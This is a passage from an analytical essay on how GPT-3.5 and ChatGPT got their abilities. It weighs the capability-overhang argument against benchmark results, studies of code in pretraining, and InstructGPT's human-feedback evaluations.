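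The Quanta interviews help explain how experts might have missed abilities in a product that anyone with API access could test. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, said that the field had for a while frowned on papers mainly about GPT-3, because it was a private system that researchers had to pay to use. He also said that academic researchers and the people in industry building ever larger models did not talk to each other much. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen considered building another benchmark but decided that this would amount to testing a company's product for free. Any experts who underrated the models may have done so because they had chosen not to study them.

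*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, so hindsight could not affect their answers. It asked for their views on disputed questions and their guesses about their colleagues' views. Respondents split almost evenly on whether language models understand language. They also greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling could solve real-world problems.

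This is consistent with the fourth premise but doesn't test it, because two researchers could agree that `text-davinci-002` writes working programs and still disagree about whether it understands them. A test would need predictions made before the launch about which tasks the GPT-3.5 models could do. If most experts had predicted correctly, the premise would be false for experts, even if they later said they were surprised.

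Some outsiders claimed to have already known about this capability. In a forum thread, *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?*, one commenter wrote that GPT-3 could already do nearly everything ChatGPT did, especially after InstructGPT, but that it took "more intentional wrangling". Another agreed and said the main difference was public attention. *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), an article published on Scale AI's website twelve days before ChatGPT's launch, presented alignment as a way to unleash "untapped potential in existing models". The forum comments were made in hindsight, but Andresen's article shows that the general idea behind the overhang argument was public before the launch.

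### Who lacked the knowledge

How much the conclusion claims depends on who was unaware of the capability. If it means the general public, the conclusion is almost certainly true. As Heaven points out, OpenAI had not pitched its earlier models to the public, so most people had no reason to know what they could do. But the same is true of most technology that companies sell only to other businesses, and few people would call that an overhang.

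The argument is more interesting when applied to experts. The Quanta interviews and Fu and colleagues make it plausible that many NLP researchers had an outdated idea of what OpenAI's models could do. Others had known since 2020 that those models were powerful, and anyone who doubted it could have paid for API access and tested them. The researchers with outdated views had failed to recognise the capability mostly because they hadn't tried the models.

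In the strongest version of the argument, which is closest to Clark's original meaning, neither OpenAI nor its customers knew about the abilities. Supporting it would require evidence of an ability that users first discovered in ChatGPT and that the older models also had. The testimony contains no such case, and much of it is evidence against this version. Leike and Schulman described a system whose abilities they thought they knew, and Altman later said he had expected some outside developer to build a chatbot like ChatGPT.

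In November 2022, OpenAI had substantial capability unknown to outsiders, but most of it was probably in GPT-4, which had finished training three months earlier. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so its launch did not reveal that capability, which stayed hidden until OpenAI released GPT-4 the following March.

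## Tracing GPT-3.5's abilities to code, instruction tuning and human feedback

The second premise of the overhang argument, that ChatGPT's impressive abilities came from its base model, is difficult to check from outside OpenAI. In *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to infer from the released GPT-3.5 models how they had been trained.

They put OpenAI's models in order, noted what each could do that its predecessor could not, and credited the new abilities to the training that came in between. If a model can't write a working program before training on code and can afterwards, the code is the obvious explanation. This method works well when a single known step separates two models, but that is rarely true of OpenAI's models, so some of the attributions are much more reliable than others.

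### Which training step gets the credit

The original GPT-3 could write fluent text, had a good deal of factual knowledge, and was capable of in-context learning, or picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. Fu, Peng and Khot credited all three abilities to pretraining, the only training GPT-3 had gone through. Its fluency follows from practice at predicting text, and its knowledge must have come from the 300 billion tokens it trained on. They called the source of in-context learning "elusive" and guessed that it came from examples of the same task often appearing one after another in the training data.

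They credited instruction tuning with the ability to respond to instructions, including kinds absent from the tuning data. The ability to program came from training on code, and they thought step-by-step reasoning probably did too.

Fu, Peng and Khot credited RLHF with most of what was new in `text-davinci-003` and ChatGPT. Answers became longer, and ChatGPT's users had to ask for a single sentence if they wanted one. ChatGPT gave balanced answers on political subjects and refused improper requests, partly through a separate content filter. It also declined questions about events after its training data ended, which surprised them most because they saw RLHF as a way to make answers safe and acceptable, not to teach a model the limits of its knowledge.

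They thought these gains involved tradeoffs. In their view, `text-davinci-002` followed instructions without examples better than its base model did, but learned less from examples in the prompt. `text-davinci-003` recovered some of that ability, while ChatGPT lost nearly all of it in exchange for the ability to keep track of a conversation. The evidence for the two newest models was thin because `text-davinci-003` was two weeks old and researchers could not easily run standard tests on ChatGPT, which was not in the API. The comparison therefore relied on what users had noticed.

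Fu, Peng and Khot graded their main claims by how well the evidence supported them. They concluded that training on many kinds of instruction helps a model handle new ones, and at least four papers supported this. They considered the link between code and reasoning only a hypothesis, because it had some evidence but not enough. Their view that GPT-3.5 came from a larger base model than GPT-3 was an educated guess.

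### Unlocking and injecting abilities

Fu, Peng and Khot also asked whether each kind of training "unlocks" abilities that a model already has or "injects" new ones. Like OpenAI before them, they based their answer mainly on the amount of data. InstructGPT's post-training had used only about 77,000 prompts. Tuning Google's large language model PaLM to follow instructions took 0.4 per cent of the computing power used in pretraining. They inferred that instruction tuning and RLHF only unlock abilities, and that by the time OpenAI had built `code-davinci-002`, "all the abilities are there".

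The same reasoning led them to the opposite conclusion about code. The Codex paper described 159 gigabytes of code, equal to about 28 per cent of the 570 gigabytes of data behind GPT-3. That is enough to teach a model something substantial, so they thought training on code might have added the ability to reason.

They found the unlocking hypothesis "hard not to believe", but a little data can still teach a narrow skill. The same caveat applies to OpenAI's version of the hypothesis. For instance, RLHF may have taught ChatGPT a simple new habit of refusing whenever a question mentions a late date.

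The choice of tasks in the tuning data could also matter. Ye and colleagues found that `text-davinci-001` did badly at labelling names and parts of speech, but answered questions about a passage roughly as well as its successors. They suspected that its supervised training had covered some of these tasks and not others. They could not check, because OpenAI had not disclosed the training tasks.

Fu, Peng and Khot pointed out a consequence that others could test with OPT, Meta's open model built to resemble GPT-3. If the later abilities were already latent in GPT-3, they should be latent in OPT too, and the right tuning should bring them out. If OpenAI had started from a different base model, tuning OPT might never reproduce ChatGPT.

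### The clues that pointed to code

The code hypothesis is about chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Suppose a baker makes four trays of twelve rolls and sells thirty. A model using chain of thought would work out how many are left by writing that four times twelve is 48, then that 48 minus 30 is 18, rather than producing "18" in a single step. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to do this by putting a few solved problems, with their working, in the prompt. With eight such examples, the largest PaLM model achieved the best result then reported on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems.

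Some models benefited far more than others, and Fu, Peng and Khot looked for what the successful ones had in common. The original GPT-3, which they described as having no training on code, could not do chain-of-thought reasoning. `text-davinci-001` was instruction-tuned but, they presumed, not trained on code. They first wrote that it couldn't do chain of thought at all. After Denny Zhou, one of Wei's co-authors, corrected them, they wrote that it could, but much less well. Instruction tuning was therefore probably not the main cause of the ability.

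`code-davinci-002` and its descendants could reason step by step, and OpenAI had trained them on a great deal of code. PaLM could also reason step by step, and its training data included code, although the post gives the share as 5 per cent in one place and 8 per cent in another.

A smaller Codex model, `code-cushman-001`, provides a better clue. It had about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion, yet it sometimes reasoned better than `text-davinci-001`. Size can't explain that result, because it should have favoured the larger model. Fu, Peng and Khot added that `code-cushman-001` and other models trained on code had done well on the reasoning tests in HELM, Stanford University's large comparison of language models.

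Their intuition was that code might help because a program breaks a task into steps, as a person does when solving a problem on paper. Code also contains long-range connections, such as a bracket that closes many lines after it opens or a call to a function defined much earlier, whereas the next word of ordinary prose often depends mostly on the words just before it.

Later models fitted the same pattern. *StarCoder* (2023) describes an open model trained on code and text that generally did much better on HELM's natural-language reasoning tasks than other models with openly released parameters. Its developers speculated that the mixture of code and text had helped. This is only a correlation, a limitation Fu, Peng and Khot had already acknowledged in their own evidence.

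Fu, Peng and Khot proposed comparing `code-cushman-001` with Google's T5 and with Flan-T5, the instruction-tuned version of T5. All three have 11 or 12 billion parameters, and they thought the models differed only in code training and instruction tuning. But T5 has a different architecture from the GPT models, so the comparison would still have mixed several causes. Later experiments isolated the effect of code more cleanly by training otherwise identical models with and without it.

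### What else changed along with the code

Between GPT-3 and `code-davinci-002`, OpenAI changed a good deal more than the amount of code:

- The text was newer. GPT-3's web data ran from 2016 to 2019, while the training data for `code-davinci-002` ran into 2021.
- The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. GPT-3's design makes it hard to extend the window without further training, which is one reason Fu, Peng and Khot doubted that OpenAI had started from the original GPT-3.
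- The model may have been larger. They suggested that OpenAI might have used a mixture of experts, a design that adds parameters but uses only some of them for each token.
- OpenAI probably used more computing power. Even if it did start from GPT-3, training on billions of lines of code would have meant a lot of extra training.

If a reasoning score rises by 40 points between two such models, the comparison shows only the combined effect of their differences, so code might account for all 40 points or none. Comparing GPT-3 with PaLM doesn't help much to isolate the effect of code, because PaLM was also about three times as large and came from a different company with different data.

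These problems are serious for the code hypothesis but less so for the overhang argument. The second premise doesn't depend on whether GPT-3.5's reasoning came from code, newer text or a bigger network, as long as the base model had it before post-training began.

Fu, Peng and Khot thought it "very likely" that OpenAI had also tuned `code-davinci-002` on instructions, because it combined the strengths of `text-davinci-001` and the earlier Codex models. Elsewhere in the same post they call it the base model, and OpenAI's description mentions only text and code. If they were right about the tuning, it would complicate the second premise, because the model's scores would partly reflect post-training and exaggerate what pretraining alone had achieved.

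### Scores for the base model and its descendants

In *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023) collected scores for many language models on the same reasoning tests. They chose prompts with worked examples because base and tuned models can both use them, whereas testing with instructions alone could underestimate a base model's abilities.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 school and university subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has 23 difficult language and logic tasks. The last column is for `gpt-3.5-turbo`, the API's version of ChatGPT from March 2023.

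| Test | `code-davinci-002` (base model) | `text-davinci-002` (FeedME) | `text-davinci-003` (RLHF) | `gpt-3.5-turbo` (chat model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.5 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 66.6 | 55.4 | – | 74.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 73.7 | 67.2 | 70.7 | 70.1 |

The base model beat `text-davinci-002` on all three tests. It matched `text-davinci-003` on MMLU and scored 3 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard. It scored about 3 points lower than the chat model, `gpt-3.5-turbo`, on MMLU and almost 4 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard. The same source reports scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, of 47.0 per cent for the base model and 48.1 per cent for `gpt-3.5-turbo`.

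The scores support the second premise for knowledge, programming and most kinds of reasoning. The exception is GSM8K, on which the chat model scored 8 points higher. Post-training may have improved its mathematics, or OpenAI may have made another change it did not disclose.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the scores come from more than one experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* reports its own tests of `gpt-3.5-turbo` but takes the figures for the three older models from two earlier papers, whose prompts may have differed. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which introduced HELM, found that the details of a prompt could move one model's accuracy on one test from 30 to 80 per cent.

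HELM gave every model five examples and a simple, generic prompt, without chain of thought, so its figures do not belong in the same table. Under those conditions, `text-davinci-002` had the highest accuracy of the 30 models on the main set of tasks. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model also came in the top three, ahead of much larger models. These two were the only sizeable instruction-tuned models in the comparison, and Liang and colleagues took their success as a sign that instruction tuning has broad benefits. But they noted that very little was known about how OpenAI had built `text-davinci-002`, and its newer base model may account for part of its lead.

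*Chain-of-Thought Hub* has a similar problem when it treats the number of RLHF models near the top of its ranking as strong evidence that RLHF is effective. Those models may have had better base models. Google tested PaLM before and after instruction tuning, which makes for a fairer comparison. The tuned version, Flan-PaLM, improved from 62.9 to 70.9 on MMLU and from 62.0 to 66.3 on BIG-Bench Hard. So instruction tuning doesn't have to lower test scores, even though `text-davinci-002` scored below its base model.

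### How much the base model needed examples

The base model looks strong when given worked examples, but most chatbot users don't provide any. Ye and colleagues measured how much difference the examples make by running GPT-3, `text-davinci-001` and the four GPT-3.5 models on 21 datasets covering nine language tasks, with zero, one or three examples in the prompt. They also made altered versions of most of the datasets, for instance by adding sentences or swapping words for their opposites, to see how easily the models went wrong.

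Five of the datasets show the range of results. The scores are rounded percentages, averaged over three prompts for every model except GPT-3.

| Task and dataset | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | `code-davinci-002` | `text-davinci-002` | `text-davinci-003` | `gpt-3.5-turbo` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 0 | 32 | 38 | 63 | 81 | 79 |
| | 3 | 70 | 79 | 80 | 83 | 81 |
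| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0 | 30 | 48 | 53 | 64 | 69 |
| | 3 | 34 | 75 | 70 | 72 | 69 |
| What does a pronoun refer to? (WSC273) | 0 | 50 | 51 | 61 | 62 | 66 |
| | 3 | 50 | 57 | 62 | 63 | 58 |
| Answer a question about a passage (SQuAD 1.1) | 0 | 69 | 84 | 79 | 67 | 55 |
| | 3 | 87 | 87 | 83 | 90 | 81 |
| Find and classify names (CoNLL 2003) | 0 | 11 | 69 | 55 | 50 | 43 |
| | 3 | 47 | 55 | 62 | 58 | 58 |

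On QQP, `code-davinci-002` scored 38 without examples, so a developer who tried it that way would have thought it nearly useless. With three examples it scored 79, within 4 points of the best tuned model. Its elicitation gap with a three-example budget is therefore 41 points, compared with 2 points for `text-davinci-003`. MNLI has a similar pattern. On these tasks, post-training mostly removed the need for examples.

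Pronoun resolution is a partial exception. In "The cup fell off the shelf because it was tilted", for instance, the model must decide whether "it" means the cup or the shelf. With two options, guessing gets about half right. Three examples raised the base model's score to only 57 per cent, 5 or 6 points below `text-davinci-002` and `text-davinci-003`. Post-training may have added some ability here, or the base model may have needed a different prompt.

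GPT-3's results make it harder to say when the abilities first appeared. Given three examples, the 2020 model matched `code-davinci-002` on SQuAD. Examples also raised its score from 10 per cent to 99 on a task not in the table, which was to judge a reviewer's opinion of one aspect of a restaurant. Without examples, most of its answers had been unusable. On MNLI, however, examples barely helped, and its score stayed close to the one-third expected from guessing. So some abilities were already latent in GPT-3, and others appear to have arrived with the new base model.

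### Tasks on which later models did worse

On SQuAD without examples, scores fell from 84 for the base model to 55 for `gpt-3.5-turbo`. Most of this drop probably comes from how the test scores answers. For example, one question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared at Lourdes in 1858, and the expected answer is "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". If a chatbot replied, "She appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous", an exact-match score would count this correct answer as wrong.

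The scores in the table use F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The reply contains all three expected words, so its recall is 1. Only three of its six words are expected, so its precision is 0.5. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67

A correct answer therefore scores a third lower if it is written as a full sentence. When the prompt included three examples of short answers, `gpt-3.5-turbo`'s score rose to 81. This was still below the base model's score, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

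Scores for finding names also fell steadily from model to model when the prompt had no examples, from 69 for the base model to 43 for `gpt-3.5-turbo`. The models ranked in the same order with one example. With three, the base model's score fell and it ranked last among the GPT-3.5 models. `gpt-3.5-turbo` had even more trouble labelling parts of speech. On two English datasets, it failed to produce answers in a usable format until the prompt contained three examples, and then scored over 70 per cent on both.

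Ye and colleagues also changed MNLI sentences so that the answer depended on a number. With no examples in the prompt, the accuracy of `gpt-3.5-turbo` fell from 70 to 22 per cent, while `text-davinci-003` fell from 68 to 52. Across the study, they found no general improvement in robustness from one generation of models to the next.

They concluded that RLHF makes a model's responses more human-like but does little to improve its performance. Their figures support this better when the prompt contains examples. Without examples, `text-davinci-003` was 18 points ahead of `text-davinci-002` on QQP and 12 ahead on MNLI. With three examples, the leads shrank to 2 or 3 points. The larger leads are the relevant ones for an ordinary user who gives no examples.

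The results are also evidence against the suggestion that ChatGPT had lost nearly all of its in-context learning, at least for the later API version. Examples did not change `gpt-3.5-turbo`'s score on MNLI, but they raised its SQuAD score by 25 points.

The base models' scores are the least precise because they come from only 100 samples per dataset. If `code-davinci-002` would get 79 per cent of all QQP questions right, its score on a sample of 100 could easily fall anywhere from 71 to 87 per cent. The sample therefore shows only roughly how close it comes to the tuned models on that test, but a rise of 41 points is far too large to be chance.

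### The same tuning method on two base models

OpenAI came close to testing the second premise directly when it used FeedME to make both `text-davinci-001` from GPT-3 and `text-davinci-002` from `code-davinci-002`.

With three examples, `text-davinci-001` scored 49 per cent on MNLI and `text-davinci-002` scored 70. The newer model also led by 80 to 65 on QQP and by 62 to 36 on finding names, but the older one was slightly better at judging whether film reviews were positive, by 91 to 87. Both models were tested on up to 1,000 samples per dataset, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be chance.

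The stronger base model therefore seems to have helped a lot on some tasks and not at all on others, which is roughly what the second premise predicts if the harder tasks are the ones that impressed people. OpenAI has not said whether it used the same FeedME data for both models, and better data could explain part of the improvement. Neither model was trained on dialogue, so the comparison can't show how much of ChatGPT's conversational skill came from the base model and how much from post-training.

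## Experiments on whether training on code improves reasoning

OpenAI's released models differ in too many ways to test Fu, Peng and Khot's suspicion that GPT-3.5 learned to reason from code. Several groups have since trained models, most of them far smaller than GPT-3, that were meant to differ only in the share of code in their training data. In their experiments, training on code improved some kinds of reasoning and worsened some other abilities. The results also depended on what data the code replaced and on what the researchers counted as code.

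### Adding code and replacing text

A developer who has trained a model on 132 billion tokens of ordinary text can test the effect of code in two ways. The additive design keeps all the text and adds code. The replacement design swaps some of the text for an equal number of tokens of code, so the total stays at 132 billion.

If code is to make up a share m of the data, the additive design needs a larger total:

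total tokens = text tokens ÷ (1 − m)

When m is one half, the total doubles to 264 billion tokens, half of them code. The replacement design would use 66 billion tokens of code and 66 billion of other data.

Both designs have a weakness. In the additive design, the model with code has trained for twice as long, and it might have improved just as much with another 132 billion tokens of text. Researchers can check this by training a control model on 264 billion tokens of text alone. In the replacement design, both models train for equally long, but the one with code has trained on half as much text, which may be the main reason for a poor score on history questions.

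A developer with a fixed budget needs to know the result of the replacement design. The additive design is closer to the hypothesis of Fu, Peng and Khot, who thought OpenAI had given a capable text model a new ability by also training it on code.

### One comparison under both designs

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) used both designs in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They trained five 374-million-parameter models for each mixture, with different random starting points, to measure how much scores varied by chance. Code made up to 90 per cent of the data in the replacement design and up to 50 per cent in the additive one.

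For each task, they fitted a straight line relating the scores to the share of code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers estimated from those lines with no code and with half code. The first task is multiple-choice arithmetic with four-digit numbers. The second is translating sentences into logical formulas when familiar phrases appear in unfamiliar positions, and the third is rewriting active sentences in the passive.

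| Design | Tokens at the end point | Four-digit arithmetic | Logical formulas | Passive sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 66 billion text, 66 billion code | 22 → 29 | 19 → 26 | 89 → 69 |
| Additive | 132 billion text, 132 billion code | 17 → 35 | 16 → 24 | 78 → 64 |
| Text-only control | 264 billion text | – | 17 → 15 | 91 → 82 |

For arithmetic, the fitted lines rise by 13.5 points in the replacement design and 36.9 points in the additive design as the training data goes from no code to all code. A researcher who tried only one design could have reported a modest or a large benefit, depending on which one they chose.

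Some of this difference comes from fitting straight lines to the scores. Every row starts from the same code-free model, yet the lines give it an arithmetic score of 22 per cent in one design and 17 in the other. In the replacement design, scores peaked at 40 to 50 per cent code and then tended to fall, so a line fitted up to 90 per cent understates the benefit at the halfway point. Arithmetic also has no text-only figure, so longer training may account for part of the 18 points.

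The result for logical formulas is more convincing. Doubling the text did not help, but adding the same amount of code put the model about 10 points ahead of the control. Since programs and formulas both need balanced brackets, Petty and colleagues checked whether code had merely taught the models to close them. It mostly had not, so the models trained with code seem to have got better at working out which noun belongs with which verb.

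On passive sentences, the model with added code ended about 17 points behind the control. Scores on general knowledge, such as how many legs a horse has, also fell by 4 or 5 points in both designs when code made up half the training data. Petty and colleagues concluded that code helps on balance across BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks. But on the multiple-choice tasks in the replacement design, the average effect was not statistically significant. Code clearly made results more uneven across tasks, with larger gains on the tasks it helped most.

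### The best amount of code

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, used the replacement design to look for the best proportion of code. They trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0 to 100 per cent. The model with 25 per cent code did best on reasoning, scoring 3.4 per cent higher than the model with none, a small gain that would raise a score of 50 to just under 52. Reasoning performance held up until code reached 75 per cent of the data, then fell quickly.

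Factual knowledge was already 3.4 per cent lower when code made up a quarter of the training data, and 31 per cent lower when it made up three-quarters. One would expect this decline when code replaces text that contains the facts.

The order of the training data seemed to matter more than the proportion of code. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of mostly text scored 8.8 per cent higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. OpenAI trained Codex on text first and then code, so this gain may not apply to it.

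"Reasoning" also means different things in these studies. Aryabumi and colleagues used 11 tests of skills such as completing a sentence sensibly or judging whether one statement follows from another. A model could improve on these without getting better at solving long mathematical problems.

### Code in pretraining and in instruction tuning

An earlier paper, *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023), compared introducing code at different stages of training. The researchers trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python, then compared it with PanGu, an existing model of the same size trained only on text.

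The model with code scored higher on all four tests of general reasoning. Its score rose from 32.2 to 36.1 per cent on analogies, from 27.0 to 28.7 on legal questions and from 36.4 to 40.9 on logic, but only from 45.9 to 46.1 on science. Every logic score in the paper is a multiple of 1/22, which suggests that the test had 22 questions and that the model with code answered just one more correctly.

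This experiment added code to the training data without a control model trained on additional text instead. Petty and colleagues pointed out that the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and PanGu on about 26.5 billion, and that the two also differed slightly in architecture and training settings. The gains may therefore have come from the code or from the extra training.

Ma and colleagues then instruction-tuned the text-only model with and without code. Adding code slightly improved its legal and logic scores but lowered its science and analogy scores. They concluded that code helps general reasoning more during pretraining than during instruction tuning.

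Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models*, got a more favourable result for instruction tuning. They sorted real conversations with ChatGPT into those about code and those about other things, left out the mathematical ones, and made three training sets of about 10,000 conversations each. One had no code, one was half code and one was all code. They tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from six families on these sets and tested them on 12 reasoning tasks.

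In every model family, tuning on code produced a higher average score than tuning on general conversation. The gain ranged from 1.5 percentage points for Llama 3 to 10.3 for Mistral, which scored 52.3 per cent when tuned on code and 42.0 per cent when tuned on conversation. Larger Llama models, with 13 billion parameters, also improved. The biggest gains were on symbolic tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words. On arithmetic word problems, the models tuned on code sometimes did worse than those tuned on general conversation.

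When a 13-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on code corrected a mistake made by its counterpart, it used ordinary prose 81 per cent of the time, which suggests that the models were not simply solving problems by writing programs.

These results may differ from Ma and colleagues' because the tests were different. Joining letters requires a model to follow a procedure exactly, whereas legal questions also require knowledge that code is unlikely to contain. Zhang and colleagues also started from finished base models, at least some of which already had code in their pretraining data. Ten thousand conversations are a tiny amount compared with that data, so the tuning probably made an existing skill easier to bring out. We can't tell from this experiment whether the models first acquired that skill from code.

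### Code without explanations

Programs on the internet usually come with comments in ordinary language, and tutorials mix code with explanations. If a model learns to reason from such data, it may learn partly from the explanations. Petty and colleagues left the comments in the code they used for training and suspected that these comments might be important.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, separated the two in a much larger experiment. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and sorted it into seven kinds of data. Their "code" category contained standalone programs with comments and explanations removed. Notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other mixtures of code and prose went into a separate category. They then trained models from scratch with and without the standalone code, keeping the mixed material in both.

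As expected, the models trained with standalone code were much better at programming, but they scored 14.38 per cent lower on mathematics overall. Most of the loss was on difficult problems, and the effect on the school-level GSM8K was comparatively small. Zhao and colleagues concluded that pure code does not improve reasoning in general, and that mixed data may explain part of the gains in earlier work.

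When the researchers removed the code, they replaced it with more of all the other data, including mathematics. The model without code therefore had more mathematical training, which could explain its lead. The result shows that, for mathematics, standalone code was a worse use of that part of the budget than the other data, but it does not show that code damages mathematical ability. An experiment that added code without reducing the other categories might have found no loss.

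Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, tested which properties of code help models reason by altering code before tuning models on it. They removed spaces, renamed variables, swapped comments between programs, or had another model rewrite each program as pseudocode, a flowchart or numbered steps. Across 3,331 experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, disrupting the code's structure generally reduced performance more than disrupting its meaning. Pseudocode and flowcharts could be as effective as real code, and code with misleading comments remained competitive.

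The two studies looked at different stages of training, but both suggest that a model can get the benefits of code from other well-structured material. If so, Fu, Peng and Khot may have been right that GPT-3.5's new training data improved its reasoning, but wrong to credit the code in particular.

### From small models to GPT-3.5

GPT-3 has about 470 times as many parameters as Petty and colleagues' models and about 60 times as many as the largest model that Aryabumi and colleagues trained. `code-davinci-002` may have been even larger.

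Aryabumi and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with 2.8-billion-parameter models and found the same pattern. VentureBeat reported that cost prevented them from going much further, but that they expected the findings to hold for larger models. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because they varied the proportion of code only in the smaller models. For the larger size, they reported gains over a model trained on half code, which do not show how much better code was than text alone.

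Model size also appears to change the effects of training data. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. At 240 million parameters, a mixture that improved scores on one test often lowered them on others of the same kind, while at a billion parameters, scores on related tests tended to rise together. A trade-off in a very small model may therefore shrink or disappear in a larger one.

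Petty and colleagues' results also may not carry over to GPT-3 because it trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while their models trained on at least 350. If code and facts compete for room in a small network, they would probably compete less in one the size of GPT-3. The benefits of code are just as hard to extrapolate. Petty and colleagues acknowledged that their models were too small to show how code affects abilities such as following instructions and advanced in-context learning, which are central to what GPT-3.5 could do.

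### Chain of thought remains the weak point

Fu, Peng and Khot's broad conjecture, that code in the training data can improve performance on tasks other than programming, has reasonable support. Their more specific claim was that code gave GPT-3.5 the ability to reason in steps. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much chain of thought helps a model with code and how much it helps an otherwise identical model without code:

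effect of code on chain of thought = gain from chain of thought with code − gain from chain of thought without code

According to Ma and colleagues' figures for their 2.6-billion-parameter models, chain of thought raised scores on science questions by 24.2 points for the model trained with code and 22.8 for the text-only model. On analogies, the gains were 36.7 and 37.3 points, so the model with code gained slightly less. It scored higher with chain of thought on both tests, but on analogies it was already ahead without chain of thought.

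Ma and colleagues also put the reasoning into the prompt, so the models only had to use it to reach an answer. Fu, Peng and Khot, however, wanted to explain how models became able to write the reasoning themselves.

Training on code may help models learn to write out reasoning steps. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on some programs with examples of their outputs, then on only the source code of other programs. The models could sometimes work out the new programs' outputs for given inputs, and did so more reliably when they wrote out the steps. They also learned much better from code than from English descriptions of the same procedures. So a model can learn a procedure from a program and later carry it out in steps. But the experiments fine-tuned models that had already finished pretraining, so they do not show where the ability to write out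 steps originally came from.

A direct test would require two large base models trained on the same text, one of which was also trained on code, and a text-only control to account for the extra training. Researchers would have to test each model with and without chain of thought, letting it write its own reasoning steps. None of these studies ran such a test at close to GPT-3's size. The argument that training on code improved GPT-3.5's chain-of-thought reasoning still depends mainly on the comparisons between released models that Fu, Peng and Khot made in December 2022.

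## What human-feedback training changed: user preference and test scores

Most of OpenAI's customers used versions of GPT-3.5 that had been through post-training. The third premise of the overhang argument is that post-training made the base model's existing abilities easier to use and added few new ones. The evidence on this premise includes how often people prefer one model's answers to another's and how many problems each model solves.

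User preference and test scores can easily diverge. If someone asks for the boiling point of water, one model might reply "100" and another might give a full sentence with the temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Both answers are correct, but most people would prefer the full sentence. People may also prefer a well-organised wrong answer to a clumsy right one, especially if they can't check the answers.

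### What InstructGPT's raters preferred

Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 with supervised learning and RLHF. They evaluated it mainly by asking contractors which answers they preferred when comparing different models. The prompts were new and came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

The raters belonged to the team that had produced the training data, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. InstructGPT might have learned only this group's tastes, so the researchers also hired raters who had not worked on the training data. The new raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

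Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. The small model probably could not solve more problems than the full GPT-3. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters could hardly add three-digit numbers, and Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that their training had changed this. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size.

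GPT-3 often did badly because it did not attempt the task. In one example, the prompt contained a short program and a question about what a list in it was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. InstructGPT explained the list in two sentences, but not quite correctly. GPT-3 did answer the question in about half of its replies, though, so a user who sampled three would have had about an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

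The researchers also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt meant to make it follow instructions. Two of them each spent an hour looking for introductory text, and they used the version that scored highest with the reward model. InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85 per cent against GPT-3 alone to 71 per cent against GPT-3 with this prompt.

A rough calculation shows how much the prompt helped. A win rate of 85 per cent means odds of about 5.7 to 1, and 71 per cent means about 2.4 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to analyse paired comparisons, assumes that such odds multiply:

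odds of prompted over plain GPT-3 = 5.7 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 2.3

On this assumption, raters would prefer prompted GPT-3 to plain GPT-3 about 70 per cent of the time, almost as often as they preferred InstructGPT to prompted GPT-3. So two hours of work on a prompt closed roughly half of the gap between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT. A longer search might have closed more, but we can't tell how much.

### The alignment tax

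Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but it scored lower on the standard tests SQuAD, DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic) and HellaSwag (common sense about everyday events), and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss of performance from making a model behave as people want. They worried that a large loss would encourage developers to use models without such training.

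Their remedy was to keep some pretraining going during reinforcement learning. In simplified form, the training tried to maximise:

reward − β × drift from the supervised model + γ × success at predicting pretraining text

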